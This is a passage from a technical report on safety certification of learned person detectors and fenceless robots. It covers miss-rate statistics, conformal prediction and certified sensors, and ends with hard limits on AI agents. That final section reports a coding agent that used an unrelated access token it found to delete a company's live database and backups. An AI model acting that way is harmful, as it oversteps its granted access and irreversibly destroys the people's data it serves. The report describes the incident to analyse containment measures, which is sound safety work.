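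**Unexpected appearance.** The Fraunhofer study gives the example of a fire protection suit. Clothing for work can have the same effect on the road. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested automatic braking in three 2023 car models, driving them at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark towards a dummy that crossed the road. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports how much speed each car lost on average before reaching the dummy. These are the results with low beams and street lighting at the recommended level:

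| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on the limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reflective strips on moving arms and legs help human drivers to recognise a person quickly. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for a dummy wearing them, under any lighting. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run of the experiment except one, which shows that good performance is possible, but a buyer could not have inferred this from the other cars. A tester could not have predicted the gaps from a few measurements either. The Honda slowed by 95 per cent for white clothing in moderate light but by only 62 per cent in stronger light.

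The Honda had previously earned "advanced", the second-best grade, in the institute's night-time rating. That test used dummies in only one outfit, a black shirt and blue trousers, and had not revealed the problem. The standard for light curtains avoids this omission by requiring reflective test pieces, but it can do so because a surface can make a light curtain fail in only a few ways.

These results may not apply fully to robots, because the tests measured braking, which depends on more than recognition, and headlights make reflective strips shine in a way that ceiling lights may not. IIHS does not know why the two systems failed. The problem seems to persist. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, in tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2025, compared with none in 2019, but high-visibility clothing still had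 effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Kurzidem and colleagues add a motion detector, using conventional image processing and no AI, to catch people the model fails to recognise. It registers movement regardless of posture or clothing, so it would detect a worker in a fire suit walking up to the arm. The choice is sensible because the two methods should fail for different reasons.

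Both methods might miss a worker who kneels motionless next to the arm. The system could handle this by recording that something entered and has not left, much as FreeMove tracked hidden space. A moving vehicle is a harder problem. If any movement stops the arm, it also stops for vehicles, and the advantage of recognising people disappears. If the system ignores movement that the model labels as a vehicle, neither method protects a person whom the model mistakes for one. Kurzidem and colleagues leave evaluating their countermeasures to the next round of development.

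### Adding a layer or replacing one

A missed detection does much less harm if a certified safeguard backs up the model. The prototype by Di Paco and colleagues, co-funded by INAIL, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, takes this approach. The lathe and the robot keep their ordinary safeguards, and the robot's safety functions reach PL d with a Category 3 architecture. The AI deals with dangers that manufacturers have so far only warned about in the manual, such as a missing guard or a tool forgotten on a moving part.

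Cameras detect printed markers on the equipment, and a trained model detects people. Antennas around the machine can also locate radio tags in workers' overalls, whatever the workers' posture. An expert system, a program with fixed if-then rules, combines the data and can stop the machines. An operator turns the system on with a switch marked "Enable AI". When the switch is off, the equipment works as a conventional machine.

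Di Paco and colleagues expect the combination of cameras and tags to reduce both misses and false alarms. Simple rules cannot do both. Stopping when either sensor signals danger reduces misses but adds false alarms, while waiting for both to agree reduces false alarms but adds misses. They had not yet built and tested the complete prototype, and they concede that determining a Performance Level for the supervisory system is difficult.

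One detail of the design weakens the claim that the AI is purely an addition. The robot's collaborative mode, in which it works close to people, is available only while the AI is active, which prevents people from using the mode unsupervised. But if engineers accept the mode because the AI is monitoring it, they are relying on the AI for protection. Failing to detect a person is then a safety problem again.

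Fraunhofer's detector can also serve as an assistance system "in addition to conventional safety measures like light barriers", as Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents it. This is safe but gives up most of the benefit, because an added detector can only cause more stops. If the light barrier stops the arm for every vehicle, a model that recognises vehicles saves no time. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* gives the aim of the same line of work as keeping the arm running at full speed beside a vehicle. To do that, the model has to overrule or replace the sensor that would have stopped the arm. The institute discussed the idea with manufacturers and TÜV representatives in late 2025 and describes the safety of AI components as "an open issue".

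Two projects from April 2026 do replace the fence. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that ran without a fence on a working production line for electric motors at the Korean company Neuromeka. A neural network uses data from a laser sensor to predict which parts of the space contain an obstacle. The robot slows for anything in an outer zone and stops for anything in an inner one. The network therefore doesn't need to recognise people, which avoids the problem of recognising someone in a fire suit, but it can still miss an obstacle.

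The robot soldered cables on 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, slowing or pausing when workers came to load and unload every 12 to 15 minutes. The trial therefore included only about two dozen visits, far too few to estimate a low miss rate. The arms are collaborative robots, designed not to injure people on contact, which offers some protection if the model fails but less against the hot soldering iron that one of them carries.

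*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the trained model, which detects people in camera images. Fixed software then calculates their distance from the robot, and the robot stops if anyone is too close. During design, a language model helps turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into formulas, which engineers then check, but it makes no decisions while the robot is running.

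The design aims for Category 3 and PL d by running everything on two small computers in parallel. Each monitors the other, and if one crashes, the other continues to protect people while the first restarts. This handles hardware failures and software hangs well, but it doesn't help when the model misses a crouching worker, because both computers run the same model.

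## Putting a number on a learned detector's dangerous failures, 2026

Anyone who claims PL d for a learned detector has to know how often its misses endanger someone. The obvious way to find out is to run the system and count the dangerous misses.

### The cost of counting

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it completes all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it does, an engineer can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

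Drug regulators use this rule when no cases of a particular side effect appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Mechanical and electrical engineers call the same kind of test zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) extends it to classifiers.

A developer needs three million failure-free hours to show at 95 per cent confidence that a system stays under PL d's limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. One cell running day and night would take 342 years to log those hours, and a thousand cells would take about four months. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and retraining the model restarts the count.

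The trials also have to resemble real use. IEC 61508 gives sample sizes for testing software in this way, but exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved* points out that these assume uniformly distributed inputs, which a factory does not provide. Only trials that include a subgroup count towards estimating the miss rate for that subgroup. If a test includes 300 entries by kneeling workers and the detector misses none, its miss rate for them could still be 1 per cent.

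Laboratory tests are far smaller than this. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif describe a cell they built in which a robot takes returned parcels from a pallet and puts them in front of a worker. Five stereo cameras watch the worker, and three models with different architectures locate the worker's joints. On 1,100 labelled images of ten people, no single model located every joint to within 50 cm, but the three together did, which the paper describes as "100% reliability".

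If the images were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 370 images. But many come from the same few seconds of video, so the true limit is higher. If the danger is that the models fail for particular people, the sample is only ten people, and ten successes are compatible with a system that fails for a quarter of all people.

Bermuth and colleagues acknowledge that the test was short. They rate the system as Category B and write that it would need to show a mean time to dangerous failure of at least three years, the lowest value the standard accepts. By the 3/n rule, showing even three years takes nine years of running without a dangerous failure, and a three-year mean corresponds to a failure rate 38 times the limit for PL d. They suggest collecting the hours in plants where other safeguards protect the workers.

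### Predicting where the worker will be

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, avoid the three million hours by splitting the problem in two. They first measure how often the model wrongly predicts a person's movement, an error common enough to count in a modest set of recordings. They then use simulation to find how often a wrong prediction would let the robot touch the person.

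The first of two trained models finds 13 joints, such as the wrists and knees, in the images from two cameras. Comparing the two views gives each joint's position in three dimensions. The second model takes the last 50 poses (two seconds at 25 images a second) and predicts the next ten (0.4 seconds). Both models output an uncertainty for every position.

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is only approximate, so Thumm and colleagues correct it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the estimate into a region with a known chance of containing the true value.

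### Conformal prediction

The method needs calibration data, meaning recordings that played no part in training. Suppose an engineer wants a region that contains a worker's wrist 99 per cent of the time:

1. Run the trained model on 999 calibration recordings and measure how far each predicted wrist position is from the real one.
2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th. Suppose it is 12 cm.
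3. Around every new prediction, draw a sphere with a radius of 12 cm.

If the new movement comes from the same source as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than the 990th calibration error.

With n calibration examples and an accepted error rate α, the engineer takes the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The region then contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that this holds for any model, however bad. A bad model produces regions too large to be useful.

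Thumm and colleagues add a refinement. Before sorting, they divide each error by the uncertainty that the model gave for that position. The sorted list then yields a multiplier q instead of a fixed distance, and the sphere around a predicted joint has the radius

r = q × σ

where σ is the model's uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation in the direction where it is largest. A wrist in plain view gets a small sphere, and one half hidden behind a box gets a larger one. Each joint has its own multiplier for each of the ten predicted moments. The target is 99.99 per cent, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples, since a shorter list has no error that ranks high enough.

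The guarantee is an average over all inputs, because a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of regions that satisfy a 90 per cent guarantee by always being right for 90 per cent of people and always wrong for the other 10 per cent. With a 99.99 per cent guarantee, the spheres could fail every time for a posture that makes up one image in 10,000. An engineer can calibrate separately for each group, but has to know the groups in advance and collect 9,999 examples of each.

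The ranking argument also fails if new data differ from the calibration data. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a change in the inputs alone can make the method "catastrophically fail", and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar warning about high-stakes uses. Human movement is a difficult case even without a new factory or new clothing. *CUPS* (Zhang and Carlone, 2025) describes human pose data as "not fully exchangeable", meaning that the examples are not interchangeable in the way the ranking argument requires.

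### A fixed check every four milliseconds

SARA shield, a program with no trained model, determines whether the robot may move. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses reachability analysis to calculate every position the robot and the person could occupy within a given time.

The combined system uses the spheres to work out the person's share of that space. The software joins the spheres of neighbouring joints, such as the elbow and the wrist, and adds the thickness of the limb from a table of body measurements. It also enlarges the result to cover movement between two predicted moments, assuming the person moves at up to 2 metres per second. The robot may continue only if it can stop before its path meets any of these regions. SARA shield repeats the check every 4 milliseconds.

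SARA shield is a fixed program whose safety depends on the regions it receives. The moving robot cannot hit the person if every joint is inside its sphere, but SARA shield may allow a movement that hits a wrist outside its sphere.

### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee fails on unfamiliar data, so a second check looks for out-of-distribution inputs. It uses the score from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024), which estimates how poorly the training data determine the model's output for a new image. The score is high if small changes to the model's parameters would change its output on that image a lot but barely affect its output on the training data.

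When an image scores too high, the software replaces the pose with the one it had already predicted for that moment. It accepts a new prediction of movement only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it keeps using the old prediction, which runs out after 0.4 seconds. This avoids many interruptions, but Thumm and colleagues concede that the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions.

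An image without a person also counts as unfamiliar, so the system never treats a failure to find anyone as evidence that the cell is empty. This precaution is sensible, but it works only because the system assumes that exactly one person is always present.

The check performed very well, but on easy tests. Given a familiar image and an unfamiliar one of a tiger, it scored the tiger higher 99.8 per cent of the time. For movement, the unfamiliar examples were recordings with their frames shuffled. Miani and colleagues' own tests included photographs of food and rotated or corrupted images. These tests don't show that the check would flag a worker in a welding mask, who looks much more like the people in the training data than a tiger does.

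### From failed predictions to failures per hour

Thumm and colleagues call a prediction failed if any joint is outside its sphere at any predicted moment. A dangerous failure also requires SARA shield to approve a movement in which the robot touches the person. They count every such contact, even one too gentle to injure anybody. The hourly rate is then

PFHD = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N is the number of checks per hour, P(F) is the chance that a prediction fails, and P(D | F) is the chance that a failed prediction leads to contact.

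**Checks per hour.** An hour has 3,600 seconds, and one check every 4 milliseconds makes 900,000.

**Failed predictions.** The team used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement, and found 436 failures in the recordings of the test person. The failure probability in the calculation is 0.013, far above one in 10,000, because a prediction includes 130 spheres and fails if any one of them is bad.

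The team replayed the failed predictions in simulation 265 billion times, each time placing the person at a random position and orientation around a robot that was moving objects from one place to another. The robot touched the person in 4 of these replays.

Multiplying 900,000 by 0.013 gives 11,700 failed predictions an hour, or more than three a second. Multiplying that by 4 in 265 billion gives about 0.00000018 contacts an hour. The published figure is higher because it allows for the possibility that the long-run average is larger than the 4 contacts observed. At the confidence the team chose, 99.999 per cent for the whole calculation, the upper limit is about 21.5. Using 21.5 in place of 4 gives 0.00000095 per hour, or one dangerous failure in 120 years, which is just inside PL d.

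A fifth contact would have raised the figure to about 0.00000103, just outside PL d. This narrow margin isn't a serious objection, because more simulated placements would be easy to run and would reduce the allowance for chance.

The formula is much sounder than the Fraunhofer calculation with nine frames, which multiplied miss rates as if successive frames were independent. This formula uses N only to add up the chance of failure over all the checks in an hour, and the expected total is the same whether failures are spread out or clustered. Independence still matters for the confidence in P(F). Successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the team calculated that confidence with a much smaller effective sample.

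They ran the same simulation with three other ways of sizing the regions:

| How the system sizes the regions | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Contacts | Upper limit on PFHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case movement | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0 | 0.00000016 |
| Conformal, one multiplier throughout | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Conformal, a multiplier for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 4 | 0.00000095 |
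| The model's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 24,722 | 0.016 |

The last row is the best argument for conformal prediction. It shows that using the model's uncertainty without calibration, and assuming that errors follow a bell curve, leads to a dangerous failure about every 62 hours. Calibration lowers the limit on the failure rate by a factor of about 17,000.

The worst-case row follows ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines, and assumes that every joint in the person's body could move in any direction at 2 metres per second. Its limit is about a sixth of the main method's, but its median region is 7.6 times as large, so the robot would have to slow or stop more often. This row also depends on a trained model, because the worst-case assumption covers only where the person might go next, and the first model still has to find the person.

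The single multiplier has the lowest failure rate of the four, and its median region is smaller than in the worst-case row, so it looks like the better choice for a cautious engineer. However, one region in twenty is larger than 6 cubic metres, and the robot could do little work near one that large.

### What the number depends on

Of the seven people recorded, five supplied the training data, one supplied the tuning and calibration data, and one supplied the test data. The 99.999 per cent confidence therefore accounts for random variation within one person's recordings and in the simulated placements, but not for differences between that person and other people. Those differences already show in the results. The spheres should have missed 1 joint position in 10,000, but for the test person they missed 1.6 in 10,000. In an earlier version of the paper, regions calibrated to contain 99 per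 cent of positions contained only 98.25 per cent, apparently because the test person moved faster than the person in the calibration data.

The 265 billion placements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they replay the same 436 failures about 600 million times each. Contact was so rare that most of these failures must have been small, with a joint slightly outside its sphere. A model that places the worker a metre from the true position would be far more dangerous. Even if all 436 failures were independent, by the 3/n rule up to 0.7 per cent of failures could still be of some worse kind absent from the recordings. There would then be about 80 of these worse failures an hour, and fewer than one in 80 million of them could lead to contact if the system were to stay within PL d. Errors of a metre would surely lead to contact more often than that.

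The check for unfamiliar inputs is supposed to catch such cases, but it removed only 2 of the 436 failures and barely changed the result. This is weak evidence against the check, because the test person came from the same collection as the training data and few inputs were unfamiliar. Thumm and colleagues think the check could be crucial in other settings, but their experiment doesn't show whether it would be.

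The random placements matter just as much. In the simulation, the person is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If contacts rise in proportion to that time, the result would reach the limit for PL d at about 2.4 minutes an hour. Enough extra simulation to make the allowance for luck negligible would raise that to about 13 minutes. A worker who bolts parts together while the robot holds them could spend longer than that within its reach. Engineers could apply the method to such a cell by choosing placements that match the real work, but they would have to repeat the calculation, and the result could be much worse.

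Random placement also assumes that the model is no more likely to fail when the person is close to the robot. In a real cell, failure seems more likely there, because the robot's arm can hide part of the person's body from the cameras. Simulated placements of recorded people cannot reproduce this, since no robot blocked the view when the cameras recorded them.

The tests don't cover a second person, whom the system does not track, or any movement faster than 2 metres per second. The team removed faster movements from the test data because ISO 13855 assumes that they don't happen. This made the comparison with the worst-case row fair, but a worker who stumbles or snatches a hand away may well exceed that speed.

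The team also ran the system on a real robot arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it. This demonstration used a single depth camera, but the published figure is for a system with two colour cameras, so it does not apply to the demonstrated system. Speed is another obstacle. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, but processing typically took 66 milliseconds on a powerful PC, more than half of it for the two checks for unfamiliar inputs. The team leaves timing guarantees and tests on more varied movement to future work.

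Thumm and colleagues call a limit on PFHD "necessary but not sufficient" for a Performance Level. Their system has a single channel, so it cannot meet Category 3 by itself. The prediction failures alone use 95 per cent of the rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows for the whole chain. If the controller and contactors were as reliable as those in Siemens's emergency stop, the cameras and the PC together could fail dangerously no more than once in about 23 million hours for the chain to stay within that limit.

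## What had been certified by late 2026

To take down a fence, a factory needs a certified product. By December 2026 at least one company had announced a certificate for a camera that finds people with a trained model and stops the machine by itself, but the certificate is for SIL 1, which is below what a robot usually needs. The announcements and certificates for three fenceless systems from 2026 don't show that a certifier accepted a trained person detector at PL d. For two of the three, they don't make clear how the detection works. Makers don't have to publish their certificates, so other certified detectors may exist.

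### A learned detector at SIL 1

The Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor NeuraSafe meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator. The Czech engineering weekly Technický týdeník describes its use with a robot arm, which slows when someone enters an orange zone and stops when someone enters a red one. The weekly presents NeuraSafe as a replacement for the fence and mentions no backup sensor.

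Invanta's sensor almost certainly uses a trained model to detect people. The regional website Brno Region describes it as a camera with a neural network that distinguishes people from material, so a forklift can collect parts without stopping the line. Using a trained model this way is usage level A1 in TR 5469.

SIL 1 covers one to ten dangerous failures per million hours, the same range as PL b and c together. That falls short of PL d, which ISO 10218 sets as the default for such a stop. A designer could therefore rely on NeuraSafe alone only where a thorough risk assessment supports a lower level. The weekly's typical example, a line with robots that handle heavy loads, would normally need a higher level than SIL 1. Invanta says it is working on higher levels.

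Invanta does not name the certifier. Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to TÜV, a name that several independent companies share. Neither gives a miss rate or the conditions under which the certificate applies. A certificate for a camera could be based mainly on its electronics, its self-tests and its development process, so it is unclear whether an assessor asked how often the model misses a kneeling worker.

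Invanta could at least have gathered evidence for SIL 1. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure would support a limit of one such failure per 100,000 hours. Invanta had sold more than 70 of an earlier sensor, NeuraSmart, and 70 of them running day and night would log those hours in about six months. They would need almost five years for PL d. In either case, the hours count only if both products run the same model and someone notices every miss, which is hard when most misses hurt nobody.

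### Cameras that only warn

Other companies sell learned person detectors without making them the final safeguard. LUIS Technology's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes a camera for commercial vehicles and mobile machines that distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns the driver. The company aims to let the camera brake the vehicle, but it does not do so yet. Its *Safe AI made possible* advertises a "certifiable architecture" under the car standard ISO 26262, which describes the design and does not mean the camera has been certified.

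IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* describes a similar product from the sensor maker ifm. The product combines a person-detecting model with a distance-measuring camera, and supposedly recognises even a person lying on the ground. Even so, ifm sells it as a collision warning.

Product names do not reliably show what a safety function does. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists a "Personnel detection" function on one of the company's mobile robots. Laser scanners trigger it when they detect any unexpected object, so it works like the scanners around a fixed robot. SICK's safeVisionary2, a 3D camera for mobile robots, also offers object recognition, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). But its protective function, which suits uses that need PL c, relies on measured distance within 2 metres.

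The SafetySight Iridio is a safety camera that its maker designed for up to PL d and Category 3. According to all about automation's *SafetySight Iridio safety camera*, it can distinguish tampering from harmless changes, such as machine parts that come to rest in a new position. Either a trained model or conventional image processing could do this, and it is unclear from the description which the camera uses.

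### Three fenceless systems

The **Mantis MR-1**, certified in February, was the first of the 2026 systems. It is a complete robot arm with its own sensing. Werner reports in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* that SGS Fimko, a Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, certified it under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis counts 47 built-in safety functions, all at PL d, compared with 17 in common industrial robots. The arm lifts 5 kg, reaches 900 mm and moves at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed it crosses its reach in less than a tenth of a second, so anyone within reach is in danger almost at once, and the sensing has to work well beyond that distance.

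Mantis attributes the robot's abilities to "Physical AI" without explaining the term. The only technique it describes is "range-based object detection", which detects nearby moving objects and adjusts the robot's speed. This sounds like distance measurement, which doesn't require recognising a person, but the system still has to separate moving objects from the equipment around them. Either fixed rules or a trained model could do that.

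The **Sensory Robotics SR-1** adds sensing to a robot the factory already owns. Time-of-flight sensors build a 3D zone around the arm, which slows as a person approaches and stops if "someone or something" gets too close (Sensory Robotics, 2026). UL, an American certification company, certified the SR-1 under UL 1740, a standard for robots. Sensory Robotics also reports a rating of PL d, Category 3, with a PFHD of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 660 years. Such a certification covers, among other things, what happens if a sensor or controller fails (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

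The word "something" suggests that the SR-1 stops for any object, as SafetyEYE did. The company doesn't say whether a trained model helps to decide what is in the zone. University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* says that the company wants to use two university researchers' technology for predicting how people and objects move in a related product. If a prediction later allowed the robot to keep moving near someone, the June certificate would not be evidence that the prediction was safe.

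The **Sonair ADAR One**, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, is the best documented of the three. The *ADAR One user manual* explains that the sensor emits a pulse of ultrasound and picks up the echoes with an array of receivers. An echo's delay gives an object's distance, and small differences in when it reaches each receiver give the object's direction. Software turns the echoes into a cloud of points and switches off the outputs if any point falls inside a zone that an engineer has drawn. The manual describes no step in which the sensor recognises a person.

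The safety function in exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) fits this account because it requires the sensor to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability" in the zone. Sonair's *ADAR One Technical Datasheet* (2026) defines that capability by size and position. The sensor detects a torso at least 155 mm thick at up to 3 metres and a leg at least 70 mm thick at up to 2.5 metres. These distances are shorter towards the edges of its view.

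The certificate also shows how much the grade depends on self-tests. The hardware fails dangerously about 2,950 times in a billion hours, and the tests detect about 2,800 of these failures. The remaining 150 give the PFHD of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Without the tests, the dangerous failure rate would qualify only for PL c.

| | Mantis MR-1 | Sensory Robotics SR-1 | Sonair ADAR One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified product | Robot arm | Sensing system for an existing robot | Sensor |
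| What it senses | Range to moving objects | 3D shape, by time of flight | Echoes of ultrasound |
| Main standards | ISO 10218-1, ISO 13849-1 | UL 1740, ISO 13849 | IEC 61508, ISO 13849, IEC 61496-1 |
| Level | PL d | PL d, Category 3 | PL d, Category 2; SIL 2 |
| Certifier | SGS Fimko | UL | exida |
| PFHD | Not given | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Trained model in the safety path | Unknown | Unknown | None described |

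Sonair had to work out how to prove that its ultrasonic sensor detects objects, because the tests for light curtains and scanners use optical test pieces. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), chief executive Knut Sandven says the company used IEC 62998, the specification for sensors without a suitable product standard, and described detection by an object's size and how well it reflects sound. The documentation ran to many thousands of pages.

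A maker of learned detectors could try the same route, but Sonair had a big advantage because a few measurable properties determine how strong an echo is. Smooth surfaces reflect ultrasound well and porous ones poorly, so an assessor would know to test soft, thick clothing.

Sandven also told Wessling that a humanoid has to distinguish a person from an object, and that a certified sensor is an obvious part of doing this reliably. The ADAR certificate covers only detecting that something is there, not distinguishing a person from an object.

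### From a certified part to a safe cell

None of the three certificates makes a particular factory cell safe. The ADAR certificate requires the designer to calculate the failure rate of the whole safety function from all its parts. With the controller and contactors of the Siemens emergency stop, one ADAR would bring the total to about 1.56 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within PL d. A large cell might need several sensors, and if one safety function depended on seven of them, the sensors alone would exceed the PL d limit.

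According to Sonair's manual, the system designer is responsible for the risk assessment, and the safety function is valid only as part of a complete strategy that includes mechanical guards. Sonair's *ADAR One EU Declaration of Conformity* (2026) likewise describes the sensor as part of a safety-related control system. The user can draw exclusion zones, in which objects don't trigger a stop.

These conditions are normal. The TÜV certificate for a Leuze safety radar applies only if users follow the instructions for placing, installing and configuring the sensor. Even a certified robot arm is only a component, because the first part of ISO 10218 covers the robot and the second covers the cell built around it. The MR-1 may stop reliably, but its certificate can't cover a hot or sharp tool that a customer later mounts on it.

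Going from certifying a component to certifying an installation would be even harder for a learned detector, because its miss rate differs from plant to plant. The certificate would have to define an operating domain precisely enough for a buyer to check that their plant is inside it.

### The price of a fence and the value of a rating

Makers of fenceless systems argue that fences take up space and reduce output. Mark Gagas, Sensory Robotics' chief operating officer, told the University of Cincinnati that a safety interruption can require a full shutdown and restart, which sometimes takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute stoppage every hour would cut a cell's production by a sixth. Technický týdeník says that fences also slow machine setup and product changes, and that laser barriers stop production for a passing cart or even a drop of water.

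The argument about output is plausible, although none of these sources gives measurements from a plant. The argument about floor space is weaker, because a fence can stand within 200 mm of the arm's path, while a sensor has to trigger the stop when the worker is still a metre or two away. People may walk through that space, but the robot slows or stops when they do. Technický týdeník counts the large safety area as a drawback of laser barriers and suggests that NeuraSafe uses the space better, but the distance needed depends partly on how fast people walk, which is the same with a camera as with a laser scanner.

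Safety engineers put more weight on knowing how well a safeguard performs at its worst. Interviewed by Begg (2026) for *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sandven argues for known, rated performance and for keeping the certified channel independent of AI perception. He sells a sensor that needs no AI, so this is also a sales argument. He adds that the integrator and the local authority give final approval of an installation. Michael Bearman takes the same position on AI in the title of his EHS Today article, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), but grants that AI can make warehouses more productive.

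Nothing in principle prevents someone from measuring a learned detector's miss rate well enough to certify it, so "never" is too strong. But even people who want learned components to succeed support the position as a description of 2026. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) states that AI functions cannot currently provide the guarantees that robot control requires. For Hitachi, the institute surrounded a learned motion planner with protective checks and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a person entered the robot's workspace. Each check made the system safer, and using all of them worked best, but they sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without them. Fraunhofer considered the lost productivity acceptable.

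### A robot that falls when the power goes off

All these sensors protect people by triggering a stop. That is usually enough for an arm, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto a person. In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how far ordinary safety equipment can protect people from such a robot.

Their robot, a Unitree G1, walks between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and moves a one-inch cube. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side, so detecting people is the easy part. The stop then takes four steps:

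1. A safety controller outside the robot registers that someone has interrupted the curtain or pressed the emergency stop.
2. The controller sends a stop command over a wireless link, using a protocol that detects lost or damaged messages.
3. A second controller, a program on the robot's own computer, receives the command and passes it to the software that keeps the robot balanced.
4. The balancing software brings the robot to a standing halt and keeps it upright.

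If messages stop arriving, the robot halts as well. It moves again only after someone acknowledges the stop.

Established methods can assess the first two steps, and the team chose equipment of a type that can reach PL e. The other two have no rating. The robot's computer is not safety-rated hardware, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails. Most of the delay also arises there:

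| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Input to the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a timeout of up to 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a halt | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to count the wireless link at 39 milliseconds, its delay when it is working. With the full timeout, which they say a certifiable calculation should use, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

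An abrupt halt can make the robot fall, so braking harder is not a simple remedy. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot must put that foot down first. After halting, it still needs power and working software to stay standing, whereas brakes alone can hold a robot arm in place with the power off.

The team interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and tested each three times. Every time, the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed standing. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence they are compatible with a fall rate above one in five. Ding and colleagues don't claim a Performance Level for the whole system, and they leave stopping distances and long-term reliability to a later study.

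They propose putting a safety-rated computer on the robot to receive the stop command, which would extend the certified chain up to, but not including, the balancing software. They also discuss a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes while it still can. They think the monitor could reduce the risk but would not by itself provide the evidence a certifier needs. With the monitor, reaching the safe state would also depend on a trained model.

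## Hard limits and model-based monitors on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent that works on software can do serious damage without being physically near anyone. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential did not match. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, it found an access token for the cloud provider Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same call wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered its data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI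 agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account.

### One deletion and five hard limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains only the files someone has put there. If an agent deletes a database inside the sandbox, it deletes only a copy. If PocketOS's agent had run in a sandbox that didn't contain the file with the token, it could not have found the token. But Railway's servers carried out the deletion, so a sandbox with an open internet connection would not have stopped an agent that already had the token.

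A proxy, a program between the sandbox and the internet, can close that route by forwarding traffic only to addresses on a permitted list. If Railway had not been on the list, the proxy would have blocked the request. But if the agent needed Railway for its staging work, the address had to be on the list, and a filter that checks only addresses cannot distinguish an update to staging from the deletion of live data.

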